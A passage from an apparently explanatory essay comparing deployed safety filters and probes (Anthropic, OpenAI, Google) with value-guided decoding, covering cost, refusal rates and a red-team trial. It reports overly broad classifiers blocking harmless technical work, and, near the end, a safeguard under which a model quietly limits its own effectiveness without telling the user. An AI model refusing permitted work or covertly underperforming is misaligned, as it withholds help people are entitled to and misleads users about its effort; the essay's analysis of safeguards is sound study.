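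Filters also have much stronger evidence from real use. Anthropic's system, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, checks every exchange with a linear probe on the model's hidden states and sends the 5.5% that look suspicious to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. It used about one-fortieth as much computation as Anthropic's single large classifier. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious jailbreak.

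Value-filtered decoding changed about a quarter of safe answers before its benefit became clear, whereas Anthropic's filter would have stopped one request in 2,000. The gap is smaller than it looks because Einbinder and colleagues used much riskier prompts and a broader definition of harm, while Anthropic's filter covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A changed answer is also usually a smaller loss than a refusal.

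Broader filters interrupt more legitimate work. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 run classifiers on every request, and a less capable Claude model can answer most of the blocked queries, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* calls the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and says harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of the tasks in pre-launch tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model sooner and refine the classifier afterwards. For Opus 5 and 5.5, only a narrow set of riskier requests falls back or gets blocked, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

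Falling back to another model weakens one of the main arguments for guidance, which is that a filter can offer only a refusal.

Filters can also require a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of computing in some recent launches, more than the 12.5% overhead in the example above. OpenAI uses fast classifiers to find sensitive content and a slower reasoning model to review it. Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

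For a narrow category of severe harm, a filter is the better first choice, because guidance may only make a dangerous continuation less likely. Guidance is easier to justify where harm is common but mild and a refusal would withhold a useful answer. Even then, a filter on the finished answer is a sensible backup.

The production systems these developers document are mostly filters and classifiers. None of their accounts describes a prefix scorer choosing a chatbot's next words, and Cunningham and colleagues list feeding classifier signals into sampling as future work. One production safeguard goes beyond blocking and rerouting. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 limits its own effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without switching models or making this visible to the user. This safeguard is meant to make the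 help less useful, unlike a safety scorer, which is meant to find a safer answer that is still useful.
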